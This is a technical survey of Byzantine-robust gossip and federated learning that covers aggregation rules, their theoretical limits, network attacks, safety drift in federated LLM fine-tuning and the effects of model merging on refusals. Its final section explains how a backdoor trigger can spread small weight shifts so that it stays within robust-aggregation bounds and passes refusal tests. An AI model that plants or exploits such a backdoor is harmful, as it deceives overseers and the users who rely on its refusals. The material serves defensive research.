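Without a server, the honest nodes no longer merge the same set of updates. A Byzantine node can send different updates to different peers, so two honest nodes that both run Krum may choose differently. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes that, in gossip training, honest nodes may exclude different peers and therefore compute different models. It uses signatures to help them agree again on which peers to exclude. If a node signs two different updates for the same round, the two signatures are proof of misconduct that anyone can check. This method does not catch a node that sends the same bad update to everyone.

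*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents nearest-neighbour averaging, designed for networks where every node can reach every other but messages may arrive late. A node waits for only n − f − 1 updates, because if it waited for all of them, a single silent Byzantine node could stall it forever. It then discards the f updates farthest from its own parameters, which are the only ones an honest node can trust, and averages the rest with its own. With eleven nodes, one of them Byzantine, a node waits for nine updates, drops one, and averages the remaining eight with its own.

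The method provably works when at most one node in eleven is Byzantine. The guarantee extends to any share below a fifth if the nodes compute f times as many gradients. The proof guarantees only that each round of merging reduces the squared disagreement among honest nodes by about 1.2%, so halving it could take more than 50 rounds. But in image-classification tests with a fifth of the nodes faulty and four kinds of attack, the method almost matched the accuracy of ordinary decentralised training.

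### ClippedGossip and the dumbbell

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, dropped the assumption that every node can reach every other. Their rule keeps all the neighbours' updates but limits how far each one can pull:

x_i ← Σ_j W_ij (x_i + Clip(x_j − x_i, τ))

The weights W_ij, including node i's weight for itself, add up to 1. Clip shortens differences longer than τ to length τ without changing their direction, and leaves the others unchanged. A Byzantine neighbour with weight W_ij can therefore move node i by at most W_ij τ in a round.

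The share of Byzantine nodes is a poor measure of the danger on a network like this, because one Byzantine node with heavy links to every other node can do great damage, while many with a few light links may do almost none. He et al. therefore use the total weight of the Byzantine links at each honest node.

The position of the links also matters, as an example from their paper shows. Two large groups of honest nodes, A and B, are densely linked internally, but only one link joins them. A single Byzantine node has one link to each group. Every node in A holds 0. In one possible world, every node in B also holds 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to be the gateway to a third group that holds 1. In another, every node in B holds 1, and the Byzantine node pretends to lead to a group that holds 0. The nodes in A receive the same messages in both worlds, which show one outside group with 0 and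 one with 1. The correct average is 0 in the first world and 0.5 in the second, so under any algorithm A's result is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them, however large the groups are.

He and colleagues also compared their rule, ClippedGossip, with the median and the trimmed mean on graphs of this kind. The median and trimmed mean left large errors even when the Byzantine weight was small and the network well connected. ClippedGossip's error grew steadily as the Byzantine weight rose or the connection between the groups weakened. But Farhadkhani and colleagues calculate that its proven guarantee covers at most one Byzantine node in 10,240. The theory also requires a threshold τ that a node can compute only if it knows which neighbours are honest.

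### Merging differences instead of parameters

Gaucher and colleagues start from the ordinary gossip update and replace its sum with a robust rule F:

x_i ← x_i − η F(w_ij, x_i − x_j for all neighbours j)

If F is the plain weighted sum, this is ordinary gossip. The same analysis covers methods that use other choices of F. Discarding the largest differences gives nearest-neighbour averaging on a complete graph, and clipping differences at the threshold of He and colleagues gives ClippedGossip.

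On a sparse graph, having each node take a robust average of its neighbours' parameters gives the wrong answer even without an attacker. Suppose three honest nodes in a line hold 0, 0 and 9, with an average of 3. If each node replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours', they hold 0, 3 and 4.5, and the overall average falls to 2.5. If they keep doing this, they all settle at about 2.57. The middle node's value enters three averages and each end node's enters only two, so the middle node's starting value counts for too much.

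Merging differences avoids this bias. With η = 1/3 and links of weight 1, the nodes hold 0, 3 and 6 after one round, and the average is still 3 because the node at the other end of each link loses whatever the middle node gains. Robust averages of parameters have the same bias as plain ones, because each node estimates the average of its own neighbourhood, not the network's. The bias vanishes only if all neighbourhoods have the same average, as they roughly do when every node has similar data.

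### One step of the clipping rule

In CS₊, the practical rule that Gaucher and colleagues propose, each node sets its threshold from the messages it receives. If all links have weight 1 and a node has at most b Byzantine neighbours, the node uses the 2b-th largest difference as the threshold. With unequal weights, it lowers the threshold until the neighbours whose differences are at or above it have a total weight of at least 2b.

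Suppose a node's five neighbours differ from it by 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 and 10, and at most one of them is Byzantine. The clipping threshold is the second-largest absolute difference, 0.3, so the 10 is clipped to 0.3 and the other differences stay as they are. The clipped differences sum to 0.2, compared with 9.9 without clipping and −0.1 for the honest neighbours alone. With η = 1/5, the node moves by 0.04. It would have moved by 1.98 under plain gossip, and by −0.02 if it had known which neighbours were honest and used only those.

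Discarding the largest difference would have done even better here, because it would have removed the 10. But if the Byzantine neighbour sends 0.29 instead, discarding removes the honest −0.3 and keeps the false value. The sum is then 0.49, an error of 0.59. Clipping reduces the honest neighbour's influence without removing it. With the threshold at 0.29, the honest value only changes to −0.29, and the sum is 0.2, an error of 0.3.

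Gaucher and colleagues express this difference with a number ρ (rho). For any messages, the squared error in a node's sum is at most ρb times the weighted sum of the squared differences from its honest neighbours. They prove this bound with ρ = 2 for CS₊ and ρ = 4 for discarding. Clipping could reach ρ = 1, the best possible value, if nodes knew which neighbours were honest. Whether any practical rule can do so is an open question.

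Under plain averaging, a stubborn neighbour pulled the three honest nodes from 0 towards 10. Under this rule, each of them computes differences of 0, 0 and 10. The second-largest size is 0, so the rule counts the 10 as 0 and the nodes stay at 0.

A node has to choose b in advance. If b is too low, attackers can get past the threshold, and if it is too high, the node clips so many honest differences that it learns little from its neighbours. The link weights are easier to set. Each node can tell its neighbours how many links it has, and the two ends of a link then use the weight 1/(m + 1), where m is the larger of their two counts. A node that lies about its count cannot raise its weight at an honest neighbour above 1/(d + 1), where d is the neighbour's own count. With these weights, η = 1/2 always works, so no node needs to know the whole network.

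### How many Byzantine neighbours a network can withstand

Let b now be the largest total weight of Byzantine links at any honest node, and let μ2 be the algebraic connectivity of the part of the network that contains only honest nodes. Gaucher and colleagues prove that one round of robust gossip reduces the honest nodes' average squared distance from their starting average to at most

1 − η(μ2 − 2ρb)

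times its previous value. The term μ2 comes from honest nodes drawing together, as in ordinary gossip, and 2ρb is what the Byzantine nodes can undo. The guarantee requires μ2 to be larger than 2ρb, which means 4b < μ2 for CS₊.

They also prove that once 2b reaches μ2, no algorithm can have a guarantee based on μ2 and b alone. The proof uses three equal groups of nodes, each fully linked internally, in which every node also has k links to each of the other groups. One group is Byzantine, and the honest nodes don't know which. Suppose one honest group holds x, a second group also reports x, and the third reports y. If the third group is Byzantine, the honest nodes already agree, and a reliable algorithm must leave their values unchanged. Now suppose the two honest groups hold different values, and the Byzantine group reports each group's own value back to it. Both honest groups see the situation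 just described, so neither changes its value, and they never come closer together.

In this network b is k and μ2 is 2k, so 2b equals μ2 however large the groups are. With 1,000 nodes in each group and k = 1, every honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour, but still no algorithm succeeds, because the two honest groups are too weakly linked to each other.

On a complete graph, these conditions limit the fraction of nodes that can be Byzantine. If H honest nodes are all linked with weight 1 and hold values v_i that add up to zero, the Laplacian replaces each v_i with (H − 1)v_i minus the sum of the other values. That sum is −v_i, so the result is Hv_i. Every nonzero eigenvalue is therefore H, so μ2 = H. If B Byzantine nodes are linked to everyone, b = B, and the total number of nodes is n = H + B. The theoretical limit 2b < μ2 then becomes 2B < H, which is equivalent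 to B < n/3. The condition for CS₊, 4B < H, is equivalent to B < n/5.

| Method | Condition | Byzantine share on a complete graph | Number withstood by 100 honest nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical limit | 2b < μ2 | below 1/3 | 49 |
| CS₊ (clipping) | 4b < μ2 | below 1/5 | 24 |
| Discarding the largest differences | 8b < μ2 | below 1/9 | 12 |
| IOS (an earlier method that removes outliers one by one) | 8b√H ≤ μ2 | falls as H grows | 1 |

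The limit of one third is lower than the one half that applies with a server. The proof depends on Byzantine peers being able to send different messages to different neighbours, whereas a server receives only one message from each worker.

Sparse networks fare far worse. In a ring of ten honest nodes with links of weight 1, the eigenvalues of the Laplacian are 2 − 2cos(2πk/10) for k from 0 to 9, and the smallest above zero gives

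μ2 = 2 − 2cos(2π/10) ≈ 0.38

If every honest node also has one Byzantine neighbour, b = 1 and 2b = 2, about five times μ2. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though each honest node has two honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour. A single Byzantine node linked to all ten can cause this. If the same ten honest nodes were all linked to one another, μ2 would be 10, and CS₊ would withstand two Byzantine nodes. Scaling all the link weights by the same factor does not help the ring, because b and μ2 scale by that factor too.

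Gaucher and colleagues prove that for any b and μ2 with 2b ≥ μ2, there is a graph on which every algorithm fails. They caution that this does not prove that every such graph fails. A particular ring might still be safe, and a proof based on some other property of the graph might show it. Until someone finds such a proof, this theory gives the operator of a ring no guarantee.

Operators also cannot look up μ2, because it depends on which nodes are Byzantine. A network that meets the condition when the Byzantine nodes are well spread can fail it when an attacker has chosen the nodes that keep the network connected. Because b counts links, the guarantee also assumes that an attacker cannot keep adding fake nodes.

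### Why the bias accumulates

Each round of robust gossip reduces disagreement among the honest nodes and may shift their average. Ordinary gossip among honest nodes leaves the average unchanged. Clipping can shift it because the two ends of a link may use different thresholds. Byzantine messages that get through can also shift it.

In the next round, the nodes compare only their current parameters and don't refer to the original average, so they don't correct the earlier shift, and the next one can go in the same direction. The shifts get smaller because the attackers' influence depends on how much the nodes still disagree. The total shift therefore has a limit, unlike the shift a stubborn node can cause under plain averaging, but the limit can be large.

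A network whose μ2 is a tenth of its largest eigenvalue, with b equal to a fortieth of μ2, comfortably meets the condition for CS₊. One round is guaranteed to cut the average squared distance from the original average by at least 9%. After many rounds the honest nodes agree almost perfectly, but the bound allows the squared distance between their common value and the original average to be 4.7 times the variance they started with, so they may end up further from the right answer than if they had never communicated. This is only an upper bound, but it shows that close agreement among the nodes is no evidence that they agree on the right value.

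In actual training, the nodes learn between merges, and their different data keep creating new disagreement for attackers to exploit. Gaucher and colleagues show that merging several times after each learning step lowers the lasting error but requires more communication. Momentum, where each node uses a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one, also helps. Ruan and colleagues proved that in training with a server, momentum removes the lasting error due to random sampling of examples, but not the part due to differing data.

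### Attacks that split the network

Gaucher and colleagues tested the rules on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used two attacks from research on learning with a server and two that exploit the network. In Dissensus, which He and colleagues devised, Byzantine nodes push each honest node away from its honest neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues pointed out that this maximises disagreement only for the next round. They designed their own attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, to cause more lasting disagreement. It uses the eigenvector that belongs to μ2, which assigns every node a number. The signs of these numbers divide the network into two parts with the weakest connection between them. The Byzantine nodes push the two parts in opposite directions, which widens the gap that gossip takes longest to close.

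In the MNIST experiment, 26 honest nodes formed two fully linked groups of 13, and each node had eight links to the other group, which gives μ2 = 16. Each honest node had between 1 and 11 Byzantine neighbours. In theory, CS₊ is guaranteed to work with up to three, and no algorithm can succeed with eight or more. The new attack did more damage than Dissensus to ClippedGossip, IOS and the rule that discards the largest differences. CS₊ was highly resilient. The discarding rule failed before the theoretical limit, which is consistent with its weaker guarantee.

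The CIFAR-10 test had 16 honest nodes in two groups of eight, with μ2 = 12. Under the two network attacks, changes in training loss did not always come with corresponding changes in accuracy on new images. The paper lists three Byzantine neighbours in its settings but one in its result captions. One is well within the guarantee for CS₊, while three is exactly at its limit.

The attacks were strong because the attackers tuned the size of their messages separately for each honest node to cause the largest error. But each learning experiment was a single run with a small network, and the graphs were not very sparse. In the MNIST test, every honest node was linked to 20 of the other 25. The results are better evidence for the ranking of the rules than for how many attackers a real network could withstand.

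### Late messages, changing links and larger models

Deployed agents don't work in synchronized rounds. If a node waits for every neighbour, a Byzantine neighbour can stall it by sending nothing. Gaucher and colleagues let a node proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. This doubles ρ, so CS₊ now needs 8b < μ2, and the limit on the fraction of Byzantine nodes in a complete graph falls from a fifth to a ninth. A slightly finer calculation in their appendix puts the limit closer to an eighth. In *FedSharp* (2026), nodes on a one-way ring take turns and send their models over noisy channels to several successors. The paper assumes that the Byzantine nodes sit at random positions, which is reasonable for faults but optimistic if an attacker can choose which nodes to take over.

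Links may also change during training, as they do in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) and *Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (2026). The one-round guarantee for robust gossip still applies if the graph meets the condition in every round. It does not cover a round in which the honest nodes are split into disconnected groups, because μ2 is then zero.

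Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, argue that existing decentralised rules leave a lasting error because nodes keep using updates from Byzantine neighbours. They propose identifying these neighbours and cutting them off. The nodes first train for a while with an ordinary robust rule. Each node then computes gradients on two separate halves of some reserved data and exchanges them with its neighbours. It scores each neighbour by how far that neighbour's gradients deviate, and stops using updates from those above a threshold that limits the expected share of false accusations. After that, the nodes train over the remaining links without clipping. Under the paper's assumptions, they learn as fast as a network that never had attackers, with no lasting error.

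The assumptions are demanding. All honest nodes must draw their data from the same distribution, because otherwise a deviation could come from an unusual job rather than an attacker. The test also happens only once, so a node that behaves well until the test ends keeps its links.

A stricter goal than the one Gaucher and colleagues set is for honest nodes to agree on some weighted average of their own starting points. Iterative methods need at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes to achieve this, where d is the number of parameters and f is the number of Byzantine nodes to be tolerated. With a model of seven billion parameters, tolerating a single Byzantine node would require more than seven billion nodes. Robust gossip avoids this requirement because it guarantees only that the average squared distance from the honest average will fall. That guarantee doesn't depend on d, but it adds up the error over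 all parameters and does not protect any particular behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

Experiments with language models still mostly rely on a server. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines robust aggregation with Muon, an optimiser that has done well on large language models. Under simulated attacks, a 38-million-parameter model trained on short children's stories reached a lower perplexity with this method than with either of two more conventional optimisers. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses adapters for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2. The server compares the agents' adapters, looks for relations among groups of them, and gives less weight to those that don't fit. On two text-classification tasks, accuracy was 1.21% higher than with existing defences. In both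 papers a central server receives every update, and the gains are in perplexity or accuracy, which can improve while an agent's refusals get worse.

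## Telling a drifted honest node from an attacker

Robust aggregation rules reduce the influence of updates that lie far from the rest. Attackers often send such updates, but so do honest agents that have unusual work or have drifted further than their neighbours. A rule that uses only the updates can't always distinguish attackers from these honest agents.

### Ten reports with two explanations

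Suppose ten nodes each report one number. Eight report 0, one reports −9 and one reports +9. One of the two nonzero reports comes from a Byzantine node and the other from an honest node with unusual data, but nobody knows which is which. If the +9 is false, the honest values are eight zeros and a −9, with a mean of −1. If the −9 is false, the honest mean is +1. The ten reports are identical in both cases, so a fixed rule for estimating the honest mean must give the same answer in both. The two means are 2 apart, so that answer is wrong by at least 1 in one of the cases. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 2.

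The example is an instance of a proposition in Wu and Shi's *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026). With m workers, b of them Byzantine, and reports of −a and +a among zeros, any deterministic rule errs by at least a/(m − b) in one of the cases. This bound holds even when honest reports are exact and the server knows how many workers are Byzantine, so more data or a better estimate of that number wouldn't help. More rounds don't necessarily help either, because a Byzantine node can keep sending exactly what an honest node with unusual data would send.

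The median of the ten reports is 0, which is wrong by 1 in both cases, and no rule can do better here. This agrees with the limit on κ, the number that bounds a rule's squared error as a multiple of the honest variance. With one Byzantine node in ten, κ can't be below 1/8, and the honest values have a variance of 8, so the lowest possible bound is 1, which equals the median's squared error.

Honest nodes can remove some of the differences between them by rescaling their gradients. Suppose two honest nodes have the same best value for a parameter, but one node's loss curve is three times as steep. One unit away from that value, their gradients are 1 and 3. A Byzantine node can then set the median of the three to any number between 1 and 3 by reporting that number. If each honest node first divides its gradient by its own steepness, both report 1, and the median is 1 whatever the third node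 sends. Wu and Shi build their method on a correction of this kind. It works only when the nodes have the same best value, so it can't reconcile nodes whose jobs call for different parameters.

### A measure of honest disagreement

The standard measure of such differences is (G,B)-bounded heterogeneity. Let H be the set of honest nodes, L_i the loss of node i on its own data, L_H the average of the honest losses, and ∇ the gradient. The honest nodes satisfy the condition if, for all parameters x,

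(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇L_i(x) − ∇L_H(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(x)‖²

The left side is the average squared distance between an honest node's gradient and the average honest gradient. Ruan and colleagues explain that G reflects how far each node's best parameters lie from the group's, and B reflects differences in the scale of the gradients. If the honest nodes in the ten-node example have equally steep quadratic losses, each lowest at the number that node reported, then G² is 8 and B is 0. For the two nodes with gradients 1 and 3, G is 0. Their average gradient is 2 and each differs from it by 1, so B² is 1/4.

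Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, quote a theorem on what these differences cost. With f Byzantine nodes out of n, an algorithm can have a meaningful guarantee for all problems of this kind only if

f/n ≤ 1/(2 + B²)

Below that share, every algorithm still faces some problem on which the squared gradient of the honest loss ends up at or above

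(G²/4) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

At the group's best parameters this gradient would be zero, so the expression is an error floor, and longer training doesn't lower it.

| B | Largest possible Byzantine share | Error floor with 10 Byzantine nodes in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | one half | 0.031 G² |
| 1 | one third | 0.036 G² |
| 2 | one sixth | 0.063 G² |

The floor rises steeply near the limit. At B = 2, a network of 100 nodes could in principle withstand 16 Byzantine nodes, but the floor would then be G², sixteen times as high as with ten Byzantine nodes. B can also be much larger than 2, because for convex losses B² can be as high as 2(L/μ − 1), where L bounds the curvature of any node's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. At that value, the limit on the share of Byzantine nodes falls to μ/(2L), or one node in 200 if L is a hundred times μ. These are worst cases for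 training with a server, and a sparse network adds further limits.

If G is zero, the floor disappears. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker then can't deviate without standing out.

### Agents that specialise

Agents with different jobs, such as a hospital's agent and a homework tutor, have different best parameters, which raises G. The condition also limits only the average difference, so a few honest nodes can be far from the rest. With 100 honest nodes and G = 1, one honest node can be about 10 away from the others if the others all agree, and an attacker can claim to be that node.

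A strict rule limits attackers but loses much of what the specialists have learned. Agents could instead merge only with others that do similar work, which lowers G within each group, but smaller groups withstand fewer attackers. The clipping rule CS₊ withstands 24 Byzantine nodes among 100 fully linked honest ones, but only four among 20. If the 100 split into five groups of 20, an attacker with five nodes can put them all in one group and exceed its limit.

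### Can anyone see the difference in practice?

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), ten clients fine-tuned Llama 2 7B through a server, seven on ordinary conversations and three on unsafe answers to harmful requests. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge rated safe.

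| | Ye and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No malicious clients, plain averaging | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Three of ten malicious, plain averaging | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Same, with the median | 23.9% | – |
| Same, with the trimmed mean | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| Same, with Krum or MultiKrum | 27.9% | 20.6% |
| Same, with a trained classifier (best version) | – | 77.1% |

Robust aggregation rules barely helped. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ordinary and malicious clients both learn to answer requests directly and in detail, although the malicious clients' requests are harmful. In another run, with two clients training on each of five data sets, the similarities between updates showed no clusters, and Krum gave two benign clients a weight of zero.

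The set-up explains some of the failure. The server used only three of the ten clients in each round, so malicious clients formed a majority in about 18% of rounds. To withstand even a single Byzantine client, Krum's guarantee requires at least five updates. The experiment shows that these rules can fail in a realistic system, but it doesn't test them under the conditions their proofs require.

Tao and colleagues found that the updates did contain enough information to tell benign clients from malicious ones. Before training, they fitted a linear classifier to adapter updates that they had labelled benign or malicious. The server then gave less weight to clients whose updates looked malicious, which fully restored safety in the test above.

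The classifier doesn't contradict the ten-node argument, because it had labelled examples of the attack, which the argument rules out. It also became less reliable as the shared model changed, so two of its three versions stop revising the clients' weights after the early rounds. In the third and most successful version, each client trains a separate copy of the adapter just for inspection, and a Byzantine client could presumably fake that copy. The labels also record only what a client trained on, not its motives, so an honest agent that had drifted into answering harmful requests would probably look malicious too. That may be the right result if the aim is to protect the other agents.

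### Does it matter which one it is?

A drifted agent still follows the protocol and computes real gradients from real data. In that respect, it resembles a worker whose training data someone has corrupted, and it has less freedom than a Byzantine node. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares the harm that corrupted data and Byzantine workers can do. Earlier work had found that both interfere about equally with fitting the training data, but this paper shows that Byzantine workers can do more damage to performance on new data.

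Their proof measures how much the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. Corrupted data add an amount of the order of f/(n − f). Byzantine workers can add an amount of the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up at least a third of the workers. Up to a constant, the ratio between the resulting errors on new data is at least

(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f))

This factor is 2 when a third of the workers misbehave and exceeds √n/2 as their share approaches one half. Byzantine workers do more damage because they can watch the traffic and react to a tiny change in an honest worker's data, while a worker with corrupted data has to use the data it started with.

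The proof covers convex losses, a central server and one particular robust rule. For shares below a third, Byzantine workers were still more harmful in a simulation with 15 workers, but it is not known whether the gap there is more than a constant factor. If the result carries over to networks of agents, a group that mistakes an attacker for a drifted agent exposes itself to the larger harm. The opposite mistake wastes what the drifted agent has learned.

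### When most honest nodes have drifted

So far the drifted node has been the exception. The more serious problem arises when most nodes drift:

1. Robust rules aim at the average of the honest nodes. The definition of κ measures a rule's error by its distance from that average.
2. Honest nodes can drift. A node counts as honest if it follows the protocol, however unsafe its model has become.
3. A common cause can make most honest nodes drift in the same direction.
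4. The rule then keeps the merged model close to the drifted average and reduces the influence of any node that stayed safe, because that node is now the outlier.

Suppose ten nodes could merge their refusal rates directly. (In reality they merge parameters, and refusals needn't change in proportion.) All ten began at 97%. One is still at 97%, and the others have fallen to 72, 70, 69, 68, 67, 66, 65, 64 and 62%. The median is 67.5%, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 67.6%, and the plain mean is 70%. Both robust rules do slightly worse than plain averaging because they remove most or all of the safe node's influence. No node is Byzantine and the rules work as designed, but if every node adopts the result, the only one that met a 95% floor no longer does.

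The same rules protect safety well while drift is rare. If up to four of ten nodes fall from 97% to 67%, the median stays at 97%, but the plain mean drops three points for each drifted node. With six drifted nodes, the median falls to 67%.

The third premise is plausible because ordinary work can be a common cause. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in both models tested, though less than harmful training data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning typically makes models much more willing to comply with harmful requests, in some cases after only 100 examples. *FedDetox* (2026) also warns of "unintended data poisoning", in which users' emails and other private texts weaken a shared model's safety.

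### Would the drifts cancel out?

If each agent drifts in its own direction, averaging should cancel much of the drift. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that at first seems to strengthen this objection. If an update points in a random direction, the share of its squared length that falls within a fixed set of d directions is about d divided by the number of parameters. With 1,000 safety-sensitive directions in a model of seven billion parameters, that share is about one part in seven million, so random drift would hardly affect safety even without averaging.

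But they argue that fine-tuning is not random. In their theory, safety depends on a small number of directions in which even slight movement does a lot of damage. Training on an unrelated task at first moves the model almost at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss then bends its path towards them. Early in training, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least as the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows as the square of that distance. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the minimum damage the theory predicts by 16. The theory assumes that the original model's safety behaviour was already ideal, and it applies only near that model.

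Even systematic drift can cancel, though. In this theory, the loss of safety near the original model depends on the squared displacement, so equal steps in opposite directions reduce safety equally, and averaging the two models removes the loss. Suppose each of N agents moves by a common part of length c and an independent part of typical length s, and all sensitive directions matter equally. One agent's loss of safety is then proportional to c² + s², and the averaged model's to c² + s²/N. With ten agents and c = s, averaging removes 45% of the loss. It would remove 90% if the drifts were fully independent (c = 0) and none if they were identical (s = 0).

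The answer therefore depends on how much the agents' drifts have in common. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how models move towards "danger directions" during fine-tuning. If different jobs push agents along the same danger directions, c will be large. According to *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), work on safety in federated fine-tuning typically assumes that clients do some safety training, because fine-tuning weakens safety however well aligned the original model was. In its own experiments, safety examples made up 3% of each client's data. Experiments set up this way can't show how well averaging alone would preserve safety.

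### What merging does to safety

Some experiments found that merging restores lost safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averaged the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning, which reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task. *SafeMERGE* (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematics or medical questions, then merged only selected layers with those of a safe model. This greatly reduced harmful answers without making the models less useful. In both cases the developer knew which model was safe and gave it weight. A robust rule would instead reduce the weight of safe models if drifted ones far outnumbered them.

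Merging can also leave safety unchanged. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), all ten pairwise merges of five specialised models still complied with almost no plainly harmful requests. The specialised models came from well-aligned bases, so there may have been little drift to pass on.

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that several popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned models with the base models they were tuned from. As the base model's share grew, the merged models' scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base models' level, while their scores on hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Testing each model before a merge doesn't rule out harm. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that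 passed safety tests individually, but once they were merged, up to 85.4% of responses were harmful.

Averaging can also weaken safety behavior that only one model has. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) merged five adapters for the same base model, trained separately on mathematics, code, following instructions, other languages and safety. With the largest base model tested, at four billion parameters, plain averaging produced models that refused at most 25.5% of a set of harmful requests. A method called TIES raised this to 68.5%. TIES deletes the small changes in each adapter, chooses a sign for each parameter where the remaining changes conflict, and averages only the changes with that sign. Another method added adapters one at a time and kept each only if it improved the merged model's validation score. It did no better than plain averaging, probably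 because it could leave out the safety adapter when that adapter lowered accuracy.

Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that safety training produces a concentrated change. If the safety adapter shifts a parameter by 5 and the other four adapters don't change it, plain averaging reduces the shift to 1, and the median, a standard robust rule, reduces it to 0. TIES keeps the full 5, but it would also do so if the shift came from an attacker.

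## Backdoors in peer-to-peer training: why a small average error can hide a harmful behaviour

An attacker who wants other nodes to keep merging its updates has good reason to leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged. A backdoor does this, because its trigger almost never appears in honest test data.

However badly a model behaves on inputs that contain the trigger, its test accuracy falls by at most the share of test inputs that contain it. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a model that gets all of those wrong loses at most 0.01 percentage points. An agent could refuse 99% of ordinary harmful requests, comply with every one that contains a certain odd word, and still easily pass a test that requires it to refuse 95%.

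Some attacks use no trigger but still affect only rare inputs. Harmful requests are rare in most work, so a model that complies with all of them can still do well on a test of general usefulness. But a refusal test would catch that model immediately, so this kind of attack is much easier to find than a backdoor.

### From parameters to behaviour

Robust aggregation keeps the merged parameters close to the honest average. The argument that this doesn't protect safety has four steps:

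1. A robust rule limits the size of the error in the parameters but says little about its direction.
2. Some directions change behaviour a great deal on a few inputs and hardly at all on the rest.
3. An attacker can move the model in such a direction and stay within the limit.
4. The honest nodes' training does little to reverse the change.

The first step follows from the definition of κ, which compares squared distances and so treats all errors of the same length alike.

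A toy model illustrates the second. It has 10,000 weights, and every request gives it 10,000 features, each either +1 or −1. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, and refuses if the total is positive. Suppose harmful requests score about 20. Now shift every weight by 0.01, downwards where the trigger pattern has +1 and upwards where it has −1. On a request that contains the whole pattern, all the shifts push the same way and the score falls by 100. On a request unrelated to the pattern, they mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 1. The model now complies with harmful requests that contain the trigger and refuses the others as before. (A real trigger may be a single word, but one word can change thousands of values inside a neural network, and later layers can respond to that pattern.)

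Changing 10,000 weights by 0.01 each gives a total change of length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. If the honest nodes' values for each weight vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical honest node is 10 away from the average model. With one Byzantine node in ten, the best possible κ is 1/8, so even the best rule guarantees only that the squared error is at most 100/8, a distance of about 3.5. The backdoor's length of 1 is well below that limit.

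Even if a bound permits an attack, a particular aggregation rule may still block it. For example, the coordinate-wise median would remove a change to one weight that no honest node ever moves. A change spread over all the weights is much harder to detect. To move a plain average of ten nodes by 0.01 in every weight, the attacker has to send an update shifted by 0.1 in each weight, which is one honest standard deviation. Neither the update's total distance nor any single weight would look unusual.

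The fourth step is the least certain. Honest data without the trigger contain no examples on which the backdoor causes a serious error, so training on them does little to correct it directly. This training may still disrupt the backdoor by accident, and experiments are needed to measure how long that takes.

### How tight would the limit have to be?

A tight enough limit on distance does protect behaviour. In the toy model, every request's list of features has length 100, so a change of length r can alter any score by at most 100r. If all harmful requests score at least 20, any change shorter than 0.2 leaves every refusal intact, with or without a trigger. But the best rule only limits the change to 3.5. Since κ can't go below 1/8, lowering that limit to 0.2 would require the honest variance to fall from 100 to 0.32, and nodes that agree so closely may have little left to learn from one another.

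In real networks, the number that corresponds to 100 is hard to calculate for a large model, and its worst-case value over all possible inputs may be enormous. The limit also has to hold for the total change since the model was last known to be safe, and the shifts that robust gossip lets through can add up over many rounds.

Experiments confirm that close agreement among honest nodes helps. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, trained image classifiers on a network of 16 nodes, two of them malicious. They measured the attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the honest nodes' models misclassified as the attacker wanted. With MultiKrum as the merging rule, this rate was 0.1% when every node had similar data, 15.1% when the data were moderately uneven and 17.8% when they were very uneven. MultiKrum succeeded partly because the attackers ignored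 their neighbours' updates to preserve the backdoor, so their models drifted away from the rest and became easy to spot by distance.

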